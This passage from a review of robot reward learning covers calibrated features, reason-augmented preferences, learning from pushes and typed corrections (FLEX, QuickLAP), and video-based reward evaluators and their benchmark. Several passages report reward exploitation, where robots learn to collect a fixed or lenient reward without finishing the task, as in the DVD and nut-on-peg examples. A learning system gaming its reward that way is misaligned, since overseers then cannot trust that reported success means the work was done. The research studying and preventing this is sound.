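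For their simulated users, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues wrote the correct function for the stove by hand. Let d be the distance and c the heat, both scaled from 0 to 1. The calibrated feature is 1 whenever the stove is off. Otherwise it is

(d + 1)² + 2(c − 1)² − 3

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. This gives the following values:

| Heat | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 |
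|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

Suppose a person gives this feature a weight of 1, and a detour that raises d from 0.2 to 0.8 loses 0.5 points for the extra time it takes. When the stove is off, the detour gains nothing, so the robot goes straight. At half heat, the detour gains 0.74 points, so it is worth taking even though no weight has changed.

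At full heat the same detour gains only 0.24, because even a distance of 0.8 is too close. If those are the only two routes, the robot will pass close to the hottest stove. This is a quirk of the hand-written function, which gives zero to every distance below 0.73 at full heat. But it shows that a calibrated feature needs sensible values in the middle of its range as well as at the ends.

### Questions about one feature at a time

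In an ordinary preference question, a person chooses which of two states they prefer, and the answer depends on all the features at once. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues instead ask about a single feature. For the distance to the stove, the person picks the state where the robot better respects that distance, given the context, or answers that the two are equal. The network learns from these answers through the same exponential formula as for preferences, with φ′ in place of the reward.

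"Equal" answers are important because the network learns from them where distance makes no difference. The training loss weights them ten times as heavily as the other answers. Ngui and colleagues use a similar signal to teach a robot to avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup. They add motions with a closed cup and label them as showing no preference.

Once the features are calibrated, a few ordinary preference questions are enough to set θ. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this method in simulation with a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil, and compared it with networks that learn a shared representation from several training rewards. Both approaches received the same number of preliminary questions, 100 when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. Each then learned ten new rewards.

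With five preference questions per reward, calibrated features were 5.9 to 14.9 percentage points more accurate than the best rival when context affected one feature. For the block and the stove, for example, they were 80.2% accurate and the best rival was 65.3% accurate. When context affected all three features, the lead shrank to between 3.9 and 9.3 points. The single-feature test favours the method because it assumes that the person knows which feature depends on context and answers questions only about that feature. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also report needing a tenth as many preference questions for the same accuracy, but that count excludes the preliminary questions.

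The networks sometimes failed to learn that distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off, which was the example that motivated the method. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of states. In the hand-written function, the value right above the stove drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the heat rises above zero. A heat drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly 0, so the questions would almost never have included a cold stove. In the study with people, the heat had eight fixed levels, including "off", and the failure did not appear.

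### Twelve people and their exceptions

The 12 participants taught a simulated robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how heat should affect its distance from the stove. They answered 100 questions about each, which the researchers expected to take 8 to 10 minutes. Then they rated four models without knowing which was which, on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating was 12.3 for the uncalibrated feature, 19.4 for a model trained on the first 25 answers, 22.3 for 50 answers and 22.7 for all 100. About 50 questions therefore seem to be enough.

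These ratings show that people recognised their own preferences in the models, but not how a robot would behave, because participants only judged coloured maps of the feature on a screen. The study also didn't test a rival method.

In their written descriptions of how far utensils should stay from a person, six of the 12 participants asked only that sharper ones be kept further away. Others added conditions, such as a safety zone that no utensil should enter. For the stove, one participant wanted the robot's hand further away as the heat rose, except when it was holding a spatula. Another wanted the hand kept outside a fixed circle whatever it was holding. A language model with general knowledge could probably predict the majority preference but not the exception for spatulas. The robot can learn such an exception from the questions, as long as the state includes what it is holding.

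### Giving a reason for each choice

People who compare two runs of a robot can often say why they prefer one. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asked people which features of an example they liked, but this requires a list of features. ReCouPLe, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, accepts a reason in ordinary words, such as "the cube is larger".

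A network turns each trajectory τ into a list of numbers φ(τ), which one can picture as an arrow. A pretrained language model, which stays fixed, turns the description of the task into an arrow θ and the reason into an arrow ψ. The reward is φ · θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ and r⊥. Training uses r∥ alone to predict which run the person chose. The strict version of ReCouPLe also penalises any difference in r⊥ between the two runs.

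Suppose the first coordinate is the direction of "larger", and θ is (1, 1). The network gives the vector (0, 1) to a run with the large red cube and (0, 0) to one with the small blue cube. The total rewards are 1 and 0, which already rank the runs correctly, so ordinary training doesn't need to change the network. But r∥ is 0 for both runs, so the stated reason predicts the choice no better than chance, and r⊥ differs by 1. Training therefore pushes the first run's vector towards (1, 0), where the runs' rewards differ only in r∥.

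This doesn't rule out colour as the cause. If large cubes are always red in training, the network could encode redness along the "larger" direction. That is much harder if a second task gives the same reason but has large blue cubes. ReCouPLe had at least two tasks with opposite colours in every colour test in the paper, so these tests don't show how well reasons work without that variety.

The reasons did add something to the variety, though. The researchers trained rewards on the cube tasks, then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward preferred the run with the larger cube. The figures are for the task of picking up the cube:

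| Training | Numerical description of the scene | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54.0% | 16.7% |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 60.0% | 16.7% |
| Two tasks, simpler use of reasons | 62.0% | 29.0% |
| Two tasks, strict ReCouPLe | 82.0% | 70.7% |

An accuracy of 16.7% is far below chance, so the reward mostly scored the wrong cube higher because of its colour. With four tasks, strict ReCouPLe reached 96.0% from images.

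Adding reasons improved accuracy more than adding choices did. In the numerical version, doubling the data to 2,000 pairs per task raised accuracy from 60.0% to 69.3% for training without reasons, and from 82.0% to 91.3% for strict ReCouPLe. People would not have to explain every choice, since accuracy was 78.3% with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs.

The strict version, which forces r⊥ to be equal, suits the cube tasks because a single reason explained every choice. When two runs differ in several ways that matter, it removes useful information. A looser version only requires the reason to account for more of the difference than everything else does. With two cube tasks, the looser version hardly helped in the numerical version (63.3%) but helped more with camera images (43.3%). With images and four tasks, it matched the strict version's 96.0%. In a pushing task with several possible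 reasons and the floor colour as a false clue, it did better than the strict version, at 79.3% against 71.3%.

A program generated all the choices and reasons, and every test took place in simulation. The program's reasons always named a real component of the reward. A person might instead say "it looked safer", or give a reason that had little to do with the choice, and the paper provides no evidence on how well ReCouPLe would work with such reasons.

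### Borrowing demonstrations from related tasks

Sometimes a robot has only a few demonstrations of the task at hand but many of similar tasks. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, present a method for this situation called MPG. The robot also practises in the target environment while it learns. Its reward for each step is

d(s, a) + λ · (p(s) − p(s′))

where s′ is the state after the step. The first term comes from a discriminator, a network that receives a demonstration and one state–action pair and estimates the probability that the pair comes from an expert at the same task. Pairs from the same task are its positive examples. Pairs from other tasks and from the robot's own attempts are its negative ones. By training on many tasks, the network can learn what expert behaviour in a familiar and an unfamiliar task has in common.

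The second term guides a robot that has already gone wrong, where the discriminator gives little guidance. The function p estimates how many steps a state is from the nearest expert state. Training fixes p at 0 for expert states and raises it as far as possible everywhere else, but limits how much one step by the robot can lower it to 0.001. The estimate therefore can't exceed the length of the shortest known path back to an expert state. Liu and Zhang set λ to 100, so a step closer earns about 0.1 points. Apart from discounting, this term has the same form as the potentials that Ng and colleagues studied.

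Liu and Zhang tested MPG in simulation on a maze, block stacking and seven other manipulation tasks, most of which varied the positions of the objects, the table and the arm. They gave it 2 to 25 demonstrations of the target task and 200 of each related one. Its success rate averaged 81.2%, 24.7 percentage points above the best of nine rival methods for each task. Going from two to four related tasks improved block stacking, but going from four to eight didn't. Results varied across training runs. For locking a door, the success rate was 57.6%, with a margin of error of 31.8 percentage points.

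DVD, a competing method, trains a similar discriminator on demonstrations alone and then keeps it fixed. Its average success was 14.6%, because the robot learned to exploit the fixed reward, much like the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' test. MPG prevents this by adding the robot's latest attempts to the negative examples throughout training. But a reward that changes along with one robot's policy is of little use to another robot, and Liu and Zhang acknowledge that it can't train a new policy from scratch.

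MPG also cannot separate the reason for an expert's behaviour from incidental features of that behaviour. If every expert in every task moved slowly because the arm was old, the discriminator would treat slowness as part of doing the job well.

### What people have to provide, and what it buys

| Method | What people provide | Changes it can handle | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked IRL | An instruction and about ten demonstrations per preference | New positions of known objects, and changes in details that the instruction makes irrelevant | No input for an object outside the fixed list |
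| Calibrated features | 50 to 100 questions per feature, then 5 to 10 choices per reward | Changes in heat, weight, fullness or sharpness | Needs a list of understandable features |
| ReCouPLe | Hundreds of choices per task, with reasons for some of them | False clues, such as colour, that reverse after training | Not tested with people's own reasons |
| MPG | A few demonstrations of the task and hundreds of related ones | New positions and extra objects, after practice | The reward can't be reused |

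Masked IRL takes the least effort from a new user, because giving a sentence takes seconds. But someone first has to collect demonstrations of dozens of other preferences to train its network. ReCouPLe's standard cube tests used 1,000 choices per task. At the pace expected in the calibrated-features study, one person would need 80 to 100 minutes to make them, and longer if each choice involves watching two full runs. Better questions could reduce the work. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot request demonstrations only for features that it is uncertain about.

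If only the appearance of a scene is likely to change, people may not need to explain anything. The method in *Beyond Pixels* (2026) bases its reward on movement in camera images and can work with as few as five demonstrations.

Of the four methods, calibrated features best fit a kitchen where the same stove is sometimes hot. Masked IRL has the strongest evidence for a table where the laptop moves around, because it is the only one tested on a real arm. None of the four would reliably pack clay after demonstrations with only a paintbrush. Masked IRL and calibrated features have no input for the clay unless an engineer adds one, and MPG would need demonstrations of packing it. ReCouPLe could process an image of the clay, but its training would not determine the score it gave.

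GIFT's mapping can supply the missing step, and it would transfer fewer accidental preferences to new objects if the reward were trained with masks. Bobu co-authored GIFT, Masked IRL and *Context Matters*, but none of the three papers tests this combination.

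## How can a person correct the reward while the robot is in use?

GIFT infers a person's intent from the demonstrations and doesn't revise it later. If the inferred intent is too narrow, the robot will keep making the same mistake, such as leaving clay on the table, until someone records new demonstrations. A person nearby could correct the robot as soon as it makes a mistake, by pushing its arm or saying what the problem is.

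### Learning from a push

Most arms that work near people yield to a push, then return to the planned path once the person lets go. If the path itself is wrong, the person has to keep pushing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, instead treat each push as evidence about the reward. The robot estimates the path the person wants by bending its planned path at the point of the push and smoothing the bend into the moments before and after. It then compares the two paths:

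new θ = old θ + α · (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

Φ is the list of feature totals, and α sets the size of the update. If the bent path keeps a cup closer to the table, the robot raises the weight on closeness to the table and replans the rest of the run. The rule follows from the exponential model of maximum entropy IRL, with a penalty for large corrections added because people don't push harder than they need to.

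In a study with ten people, a robot arm carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high, or over a laptop, and people pushed the arm to correct it. They pushed less hard and for less time when the arm learned from their pushes than when it only yielded to them. They rated the learning arm's understanding of the task at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the yielding arm, but didn't find it more predictable.

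Someone who pulls a cup down may also tilt it by accident, so Losey and colleagues tried updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. With a simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards themselves by mistake, this method reduced the average number of corrected time steps from 5.24 to 3.56. In a second study, with 12 people, it produced a better reward when both the height and the tilt were wrong at the start. When only the height was wrong, it protected the weight for tilt but learned the weight for height less well.

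### Teaching a feature that the robot lacks

These updates work only if the right feature is already on the robot's list. If the list has no distance to the laptop, a push away from the laptop changes the weight of some other feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) adds a number β to the exponential formula, so that p(ξ) is proportional to exp(β · R(ξ)). A high β means the known features explain the correction well, and a β near zero means the correction looks random in terms of those features. Before updating the weights, the robot estimates β from the push and treats a low value as a sign that a feature is missing.

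The robot then asks the person for feature traces. To teach the distance to a laptop, the person places the gripper above the laptop and leads it away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature's value should fall steadily along the trace, so every pair of states on it is a training example. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the tests, gives 741 pairs. Once a network has learned the feature, the robot uses the original push to set the feature's weight.

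On a real robot arm, this method produced rewards closer to the true one than a neural network trained on the same number of full demonstrations did. Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, also taught usable features in a simulator, with ten traces per feature. But the researchers told them which features to teach, and ten traces is a lot to ask of someone who only wants the robot to keep coffee away from a laptop. An abstract feature such as comfort may be impossible to trace.

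Traces can also be ambiguous. Ngui and colleagues put a cup that didn't matter next to a laptop that did. None of their models learned that only the laptop mattered when the traces moved the robot, but one did when the traces moved the laptop. The researchers generated all the traces themselves and haven't yet run a user study.

### Letting a language model find the missing feature

ALGAE, the method by Peng and colleagues that inspired GIFT's first step, replaces the traces with a language model's general knowledge. It starts with an incomplete list of features and a few demonstrations, then repeats these steps:

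1. Learn weights for the current features with maximum entropy IRL, and plan the best trajectory under them.
2. Give the language model a demonstration, the planned trajectory and a description of the task, and ask for one new feature that explains the difference.
3. Have the model write code that computes the feature, and add it to the list.
4. Learn the weights again, and stop if the new trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

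For example, a robot may hold a watering can too low over a plant pot, while the person demonstrates holding it higher. Given that the task is to water the plant, the model can propose the height above the pot as the missing feature. IRL then determines how much that height matters.

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on small mazes, a simulated arm carrying coffee, and Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. They scored each result from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best). When the laptop moved after training, ALGAE scored 0.93. A language model that wrote the features and weights without seeing a demonstration scored 0.61, and a reward learned directly from the raw state scored 0.38.

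The paper describes ALGAE as better on every feature, but its results show no advantage for keeping the cup away from a person. On that feature, ALGAE scored 0.66 with new goals and 0.53 with new object positions, while the language model that wrote its own weights scored 0.67 and 0.53. ALGAE's lead was larger on Spot than in simulation because the language model on its own wrote features for all the clutter in the room.

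ALGAE needs no input from the person after the demonstrations. In the tests, though, the program decided when to stop by comparing trajectories using the true features, which a deployed robot wouldn't have. ALGAE also can't remove a feature or widen one that is too narrow.

### One correction, three edits

FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, can do both. It uses as evidence a sentence that the person types after watching the robot. Suppose a robot carrying coffee has two features on its list, the distance to the goal and the distance to a bowl, and the person types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX then edits the list in three steps, each using GPT-4o.

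The first step is ADD. The model reads the task, the scene, the earlier and new corrections, and the list of features, then judges whether the list already covers the new correction. The list doesn't cover it here, so the model names one new feature, the distance to the laptop, and a second call generates the code for it.

In the next step, GENERALIZE, the model writes the purpose of the correction in at most two sentences, for example that coffee would damage the device. It then checks whether a broader property would fit that purpose better. The scene description tags the laptop as "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and a phone as "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". Since the concern is damage to a device, the feature becomes the distance to electronic objects. Using metal objects instead would also cover the phone, but the robot might then avoid the cutlery. The prompt allows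 only properties listed in the scene description, so the robot won't avoid a hearing aid unless someone has tagged it as electronic.

In the last step, called MASK, the model marks each feature 1 if the reward needs it and 0 if not. The bowl gets a 0. FLEX deletes features marked 0 from the list, whereas Masked IRL uses a similar judgement to guide the training of a network.

| After | Distances on the list |
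|---|---|
| Start | goal, bowl |
| ADD | goal, bowl, laptop |
| GENERALIZE | goal, bowl, electronic objects |
| MASK | goal, electronic objects |

MASK is probably the riskiest step, because a person who mentions the laptop may still care about the bowl. The prompt includes the earlier corrections, which should help the model keep features the person has asked for.

The steps run in the order ADD, GENERALIZE, MASK because any other order would require repeating some of them. If GENERALIZE ran before ADD, there would be no laptop feature to widen. ADD would then insert the narrow version, and the phone would stay unprotected. MASK comes last because a narrow feature can look irrelevant when its wider version would not. After "Don't spill on my phone too", for example, an early MASK might delete the distance to the laptop before GENERALIZE could widen it to the distance to electronics.

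### Relearning the weights

The edited list doesn't specify whether the robot should avoid or approach electronics, or how strongly. FLEX relearns the weights from demonstrations, again with maximum entropy IRL.

The widened feature, distance to electronics, then applies to other devices with the same weight. In demonstrations with only a laptop on the table, the feature equals the distance to the laptop. When a phone replaces the laptop, the feature becomes the distance to the phone. GIFT could get a similar result by treating the phone as a laptop, without changing the reward.

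Sharing one feature among several objects can understate how close the gripper is to one of them. The sample code in FLEX's prompt measures how far the gripper intrudes within 0.4 metres of each matching object, then averages the results. If the gripper passes 0.1 metres from the laptop, the value at that moment is 0.3. Adding a phone at the far end of the table lowers the average to 0.15, although the laptop is in as much danger as before. Using a sum instead of an average would avoid this.

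### Seven navigation scenarios

The researchers first tested FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid. In one version, a robot must avoid a hot stove and a kettle but can ignore a fridge. In the other, it must avoid lava and a swamp but can ignore a meadow. The seven scenarios cover every combination of the three edits. In each scenario, a method received a faulty list of features and a correction such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove". The robot then learned weights from simulated expert demonstrations.

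The experiments compared FLEX with three other methods. ALGAE only adds features. MFE (Mask-From-Exhaustive) starts with a long list of features and only removes them. USF (Unscaffolded) uses GPT-4o to rewrite the whole list in a single call. Scores again run from 0 to 1.

| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | MFE | USF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Widen | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
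| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and widen | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and remove | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Widen and remove | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers conclude that all three edits are necessary. The evidence is strongest for widening, since no competing method scored above 0.83 in any scenario that needed it. The evidence is weaker for removing, since in the scenario that needed only removal, ALGAE couldn't remove the fridge from the reward and still scored 0.95, presumably because IRL gave the fridge little weight.

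ALGAE's 0.59 for "add and remove" is therefore odd. In the kitchen, adding the stove would have given it the same list it started with in the removal scenario, so it probably added the wrong feature. It may not even have received the corrections. According to the paper's main text, ALGAE uses them, but according to the appendix, its prompts are exactly those of Peng and colleagues, which have no place for a correction.

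The scenarios also suit FLEX, because the researchers built them around its three operations. In a separate check with 105 trials of each operation, ADD made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7% and MASK 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one wrong edit. Some wrong edits would do no harm, because MASK can delete a feature that ADD should not have added.

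### Five corrections in a row

A household robot would receive many corrections, and each would start from the list left by the previous one. To test this, the researchers wrote sequences of five scenes for a simulated Franka arm and changed the objects between scenes. In the coffee sequence, the person wants to protect all electronics.

| Stage | New in the scene | Correction | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
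| 1 | A bowl | "Go near the bowl" | Add the bowl |
| 2 | A laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add the laptop |
| 3 | The bowl overlaps the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Remove the bowl |
| 4 | A phone overlaps the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| 5 | The laptop is gone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Widen the laptop to electronics |

The person's first correction is a mistake, because they don't care about the bowl. It does no harm until stage 3, where the robot is drawn to the bowl and repelled by the laptop in the same place. In stage 4, the robot avoids the phone only because the laptop is there too. The person approves of this behaviour, and nobody can tell from the motion that the list has no feature for the phone until someone takes the laptop away.

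Two similar sequences involve a lit candle near tissues and a bowling ball near a wineglass. After each correction, the researchers tested the current list on all five scenes. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it. It did so well before the stage designed to require widening, presumably because GENERALIZE had already acted on the remark about the laptop. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

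### Twelve people and a simulated arm

In the user study, 12 people each taught the arm with FLEX, ALGAE and MFE. Five of them had little or no experience with robots. Five times per method, they watched the robot's current motion and a goal motion, then typed a correction. Afterwards they rated each method from 1 to 7 on five scales. FLEX had the highest average on all five, but not all of its leads were statistically significant at p < 0.05 after adjusting for multiple comparisons.

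| Rating | FLEX above ALGAE | FLEX above MFE |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of intent | p = 0.006 | p = 0.031 |
| Task performance | p = 0.035 | not significant |
| Avoiding unintended changes | p = 0.047 | p = 0.074, not significant |
| Ease of use | not significant | not significant |
| Collaboration | not significant | not significant |

The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed real differences in ease of use. It also left out USF, the single-call method, which would be the simplest alternative and might do much better with a current model than with GPT-4o.

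Participants watched a simulation because some rival methods made the arm move erratically, so nobody had to react to a real cup passing over a real laptop. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical Franka, and FLEX learned the right reward by the end of the sequences. These results are good evidence that FLEX can handle ordinary people's wording, but not that people can correct a moving arm in time.

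### "Stay even further away"

FLEX uses a correction to determine which features matter, but not how much they matter. Suppose the robot already avoids electronics but passes closer than the person wants, and the person types "Stay even further away from the laptop". ADD finds the feature already on the list, GENERALIZE has nothing to widen, and MASK keeps the feature. The demonstrations haven't changed either, so IRL returns the same weights and the robot repeats its path.

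Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, address this by combining a push with speech. A language model judges which features the person is talking about, suggests a change μ in the weight of each, and estimates how clearly the words support it. The update for each weight is

new θ = old θ + (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ · σ² + 1)

ΔΦ is how much the push changed the feature, and σ² is large when the words are vague. A larger Λ keeps the weight closer to its old value, and Λ is much larger for features that the person didn't mention.

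Suppose a driver steers away from traffic cones, which adds 0.2 to both the distance from the cones and the distance from the middle of the lane. A push-only update with Λ = 1 would raise both weights by 0.2. If the driver also says "Stay away from the cones", the model might output μ = 1 with σ² = 0.25, and the cone weight rises by (0.05 + 1) / 1.25 = 0.84. With vaguer words and σ² = 9, it rises by only 0.28, closer to the 0.2 from the push alone. The lane weight, with Λ = 100 and μ = 0, barely moves in either case.

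Fifteen people without expert training tried this with a steering wheel and a simulated car. The car's learned behaviour was closer to the target with QuickLAP than with steering alone or speech alone. People found QuickLAP more understandable and collaborative than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and the words kept the car from learning the opposite of what they meant.

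Processing the speech took about three to six seconds per correction, so in an emergency only the push would help. QuickLAP also works with a fixed list of features, so it couldn't learn to protect a phone if no feature on the list covers it. FLEX could add the missing feature and QuickLAP could then adjust its weight, but neither paper tests the two together.

### Correcting the robot or inferring the intent once

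With GIFT, the person has nothing more to do after giving the demonstrations. A typed correction takes only seconds, but someone has to watch the robot, notice the mistake and describe it. FLEX also needs demonstrations to set the weights, so its corrections add to that work.

A correction gives the robot evidence that the demonstrations may not contain. For example, "You forgot the clay" shows that the person meant art supplies, not only painting supplies, although a model may still get a more unusual preference wrong. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT applies the intent it inferred even when that inference is uncertain, so a wrong guess affects every later scene until someone intervenes.

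Corrections come only after the robot has made a mistake. Clay left on the table takes the person a few seconds to deal with, but spilling coffee into a laptop can't be undone. Inferring the intent in advance therefore helps most when the first mistake would be serious. Corrections suit minor mistakes that are easy to see, so they don't work for the phone hidden by the laptop in stage 4.

A robot could first infer what the person intended and then take corrections. GIFT stores the intent as a sentence, so a person could in principle change "pack painting supplies" to "pack art supplies" and have the robot pack the clay next time without a new demonstration. Amin and colleagues suggest refining the intent by asking the user questions, but they haven't tested this, and the FLEX experiments didn't compare FLEX with GIFT. It is still unknown how many corrections a good first guess would save.

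## Can a foundation model supply the reward for each new scene?

A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data such as web text, images and video. Some researchers now use one to supply the reward, so a person gives the robot an instruction instead of training a reward. A vision-language model can score a video of the robot against the instruction, or a language model can write the reward as a program. Either way, the robot no longer needs to compare a new object, such as the clay, with a familiar one, such as the paintbrush.

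### From matching pictures to watching videos

The simplest evaluators measure how well a camera image matches the instruction. In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) presented ARP, which uses the similarity between the image and the instruction as the reward. It computes this similarity with CLIP, the network TidyBot uses to recognise objects. They labelled expert demonstrations with these rewards and trained a policy to act in ways that earn a high total. The robot can compute the similarity in any scene, so it still gets a signal when the goal has moved, for example when the coin in CoinRun is no longer at the right-hand end.

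However, Liang and colleagues point out in their survey of robot reward models that a single similarity score for a whole image can average away small changes. Clay dropping into a bag, for example, changes only a small part of the picture.

Newer evaluators train on videos of robots. *ROBOMETER*, a prominent example from Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026; a different Liang from the survey's), adapts Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, to estimate at each frame the progress from 0 to 1 and the chance of success. In an expert's video of T frames, frame t gets the progress label t/T, so the labels for an eight-frame video of packing a paintbrush are 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 1.

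Failed runs have no such labels, because it is unclear how much progress a robot has made when it fumbles and retries. Robometer learns from them by comparison. It receives two videos and one instruction, and predicts which video carries out the instruction better. The training program builds these pairs without asking anyone for new judgements:

- an expert's run and a failed run of the same task
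- a run of the right task and a run of a different one, which gets a progress label of 0 throughout
- an expert's run and a copy with part of it played backwards, where the labels fall during the reversed part

Robometer's training data contains over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. On external benchmarks and in six unfamiliar scenes, Robometer ranked runs better than earlier evaluators, with a rank correlation 14% higher on average. Robots that learned from its scores or from data it selected succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as robots trained with the best competing method in each kind of test.

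A new user of Robometer only has to provide an instruction. However, the label t/T measures progress by the fraction of time elapsed, which is reasonable when an expert works steadily but wrong when a robot drops an object.

### Rewriting the instruction to cut false successes

General evaluators can misjudge a particular task badly. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL watch a simulated arm learning to fit a nut onto a peg and judge whether each run had succeeded. It often judged a run successful as soon as the arm picked up the nut. The arm learned to collect the reward for picking up the nut and never completed the task.

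Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the instruction before the robot starts to learn. A person gives three to ten demonstrations and marks when each one succeeds. The program cuts every demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at successive moments, so 100 frames give 100 clips, most of them unfinished. A second model sees a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the wrong answers it led to, and proposes a new wording. The program keeps the wording if it raises this score:

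(share of unfinished clips judged unfinished) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips judged finished)

In a task where the robot moves a can, the model recognised every success with the original instruction but also accepted 26.1% of the unfinished clips, for a score of 0.739 + 0.01 × 1.00 = 0.749. With the best new wording, it accepted no unfinished clips but missed 31.2% of the successes, for a score of 1.00 + 0.01 × 0.688 = 1.007.

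These weights are so lopsided that one percentage point fewer false successes counts as much as recognising all the true ones. An instruction that makes the model always answer "no" scores 1.00, almost as much as the winning instruction. The search rarely recovers once it finds such an instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues repeat it ten times and keep the best result. The lopsidedness makes sense for training, because missing some rewards only slows the robot's learning, while rewarding it for lifting the can teaches it to stop there without finishing the task.

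The winning instructions describe how things look, for example that the nut is a grey circular object, and list what to ignore. Some are wrong about the scene. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the model perceives it as red next to the gripper.

Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40% on four simulated tasks. On a real arm that learned to put a lid on a pot, it matched a hand-written success check. After about 100 episodes, the arm's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

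The drop from 26.1% to zero false successes is weaker evidence than it looks because Gumbsch and colleagues measured it on the same three demonstrations they used to choose the wording. Every negative example was also the early part of a success, so none showed the wrong object or a can dropped on the floor. The learning experiments are more convincing because the robot made its own mistakes in them. The researchers also warn that the wording could fit the demonstrations too closely to work if visual conditions change later, as they would in a new scene.

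### A test built from natural failures

A common way to check an evaluator is to see whether its scores rise through videos of successful runs. A score that only measured elapsed time would pass this test perfectly. Liang and colleagues included such a score as a control in their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K. Its correlation with time was 1.000 by definition, higher than that of any of the evaluators.

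RRM-Bench-1K therefore concentrates on cases where elapsed time is a poor measure of how much the robot has achieved. Its 1,117 videos show learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, and the failures come from the policies themselves. For each task, annotators listed the instruction's requirements, then marked when the robot met, missed or undid each one. A program turned these marks into a reference score over time. For example, the score rises when the robot puts a book on the shelf and falls when it knocks the shelf over.

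Four groups of videos separate real achievement from something that usually accompanies it:

- The robot makes the right motion without the effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- It moves an object competently but picks the wrong one, puts it in the wrong place or works in the wrong order.
- It achieves something and then loses it.
- The camera doesn't show the decisive moment.

The benchmark tests whether an evaluator ranks a real success above an imitation of it and whether its score moves in the right direction. It doesn't require any particular number, so it can include models with different kinds of output. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised in robots, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and Jev 1.14, which chooses among fixed answers. They prompted the general-purpose models in two ways. In one, the model received the whole video at one frame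 per second and estimated a completion percentage for every frame. In the other, it received two neighbouring frames and classified the later one as closer to the goal or further away.

### Good at choosing a run

The best evaluators are good at choosing between whole runs. In the 28 tasks where some runs got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete run 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. TOPReward, which derives its score from the probability of a single word in a model's answer, did so 38% of the time. When Liang and colleagues kept only the 10% of runs that Robometer rated highest, all of them were fully complete, whereas 47% would be in a random 10%.

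They found much larger differences on 34 failed runs in which the robot made the right motion without achieving the intended effect or broke one of the instruction's requirements. The table's first column gives the share of these failures with a final score at least as high as the median for completed runs of the same task. The other two columns show how many of the drops in the reference score the evaluator detected, and how many of the drops it reported were real.

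| Evaluator | Failed runs scored like successes | Falls noticed | Reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 6% | 24% | 74% |
| Robometer | 9% | 26% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 12% | 24% | 70% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% | 27% | 28% |
| TOPReward | 56% | 50% | 11% |

Each video of a failed run counts for about three percentage points in the first column, so Flora-Rewarder leads GPT-6.1 Sol by one video. The gap between the top four and the bottom two is too large for one video to explain.

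GIFT can score a planned movement before the arm starts because it works from object names and positions. A video evaluator needs footage, so in a new scene it can only score a movement after the robot has made it, or score a simulated or generated video of what might happen. The survey includes several methods that score predicted videos, but an error in the prediction then becomes an error in the reward.

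### Poor at noticing lost progress

No evaluator in the benchmark reliably detected when the task went backwards. The reference score changed 17,381 times from one second to the next, and 9.8% of these changes were falls, so an evaluator that reported falls at random would be right about 10% of the time. TOPReward detected half the falls, mainly because it reported so many, including 44% of the times the score rose. GPT-6.1 Sol rarely reported a false fall but missed three-quarters of the real ones. When it compared neighbouring frames instead, it detected 36% of the falls, and only 33% of those it reported were real.

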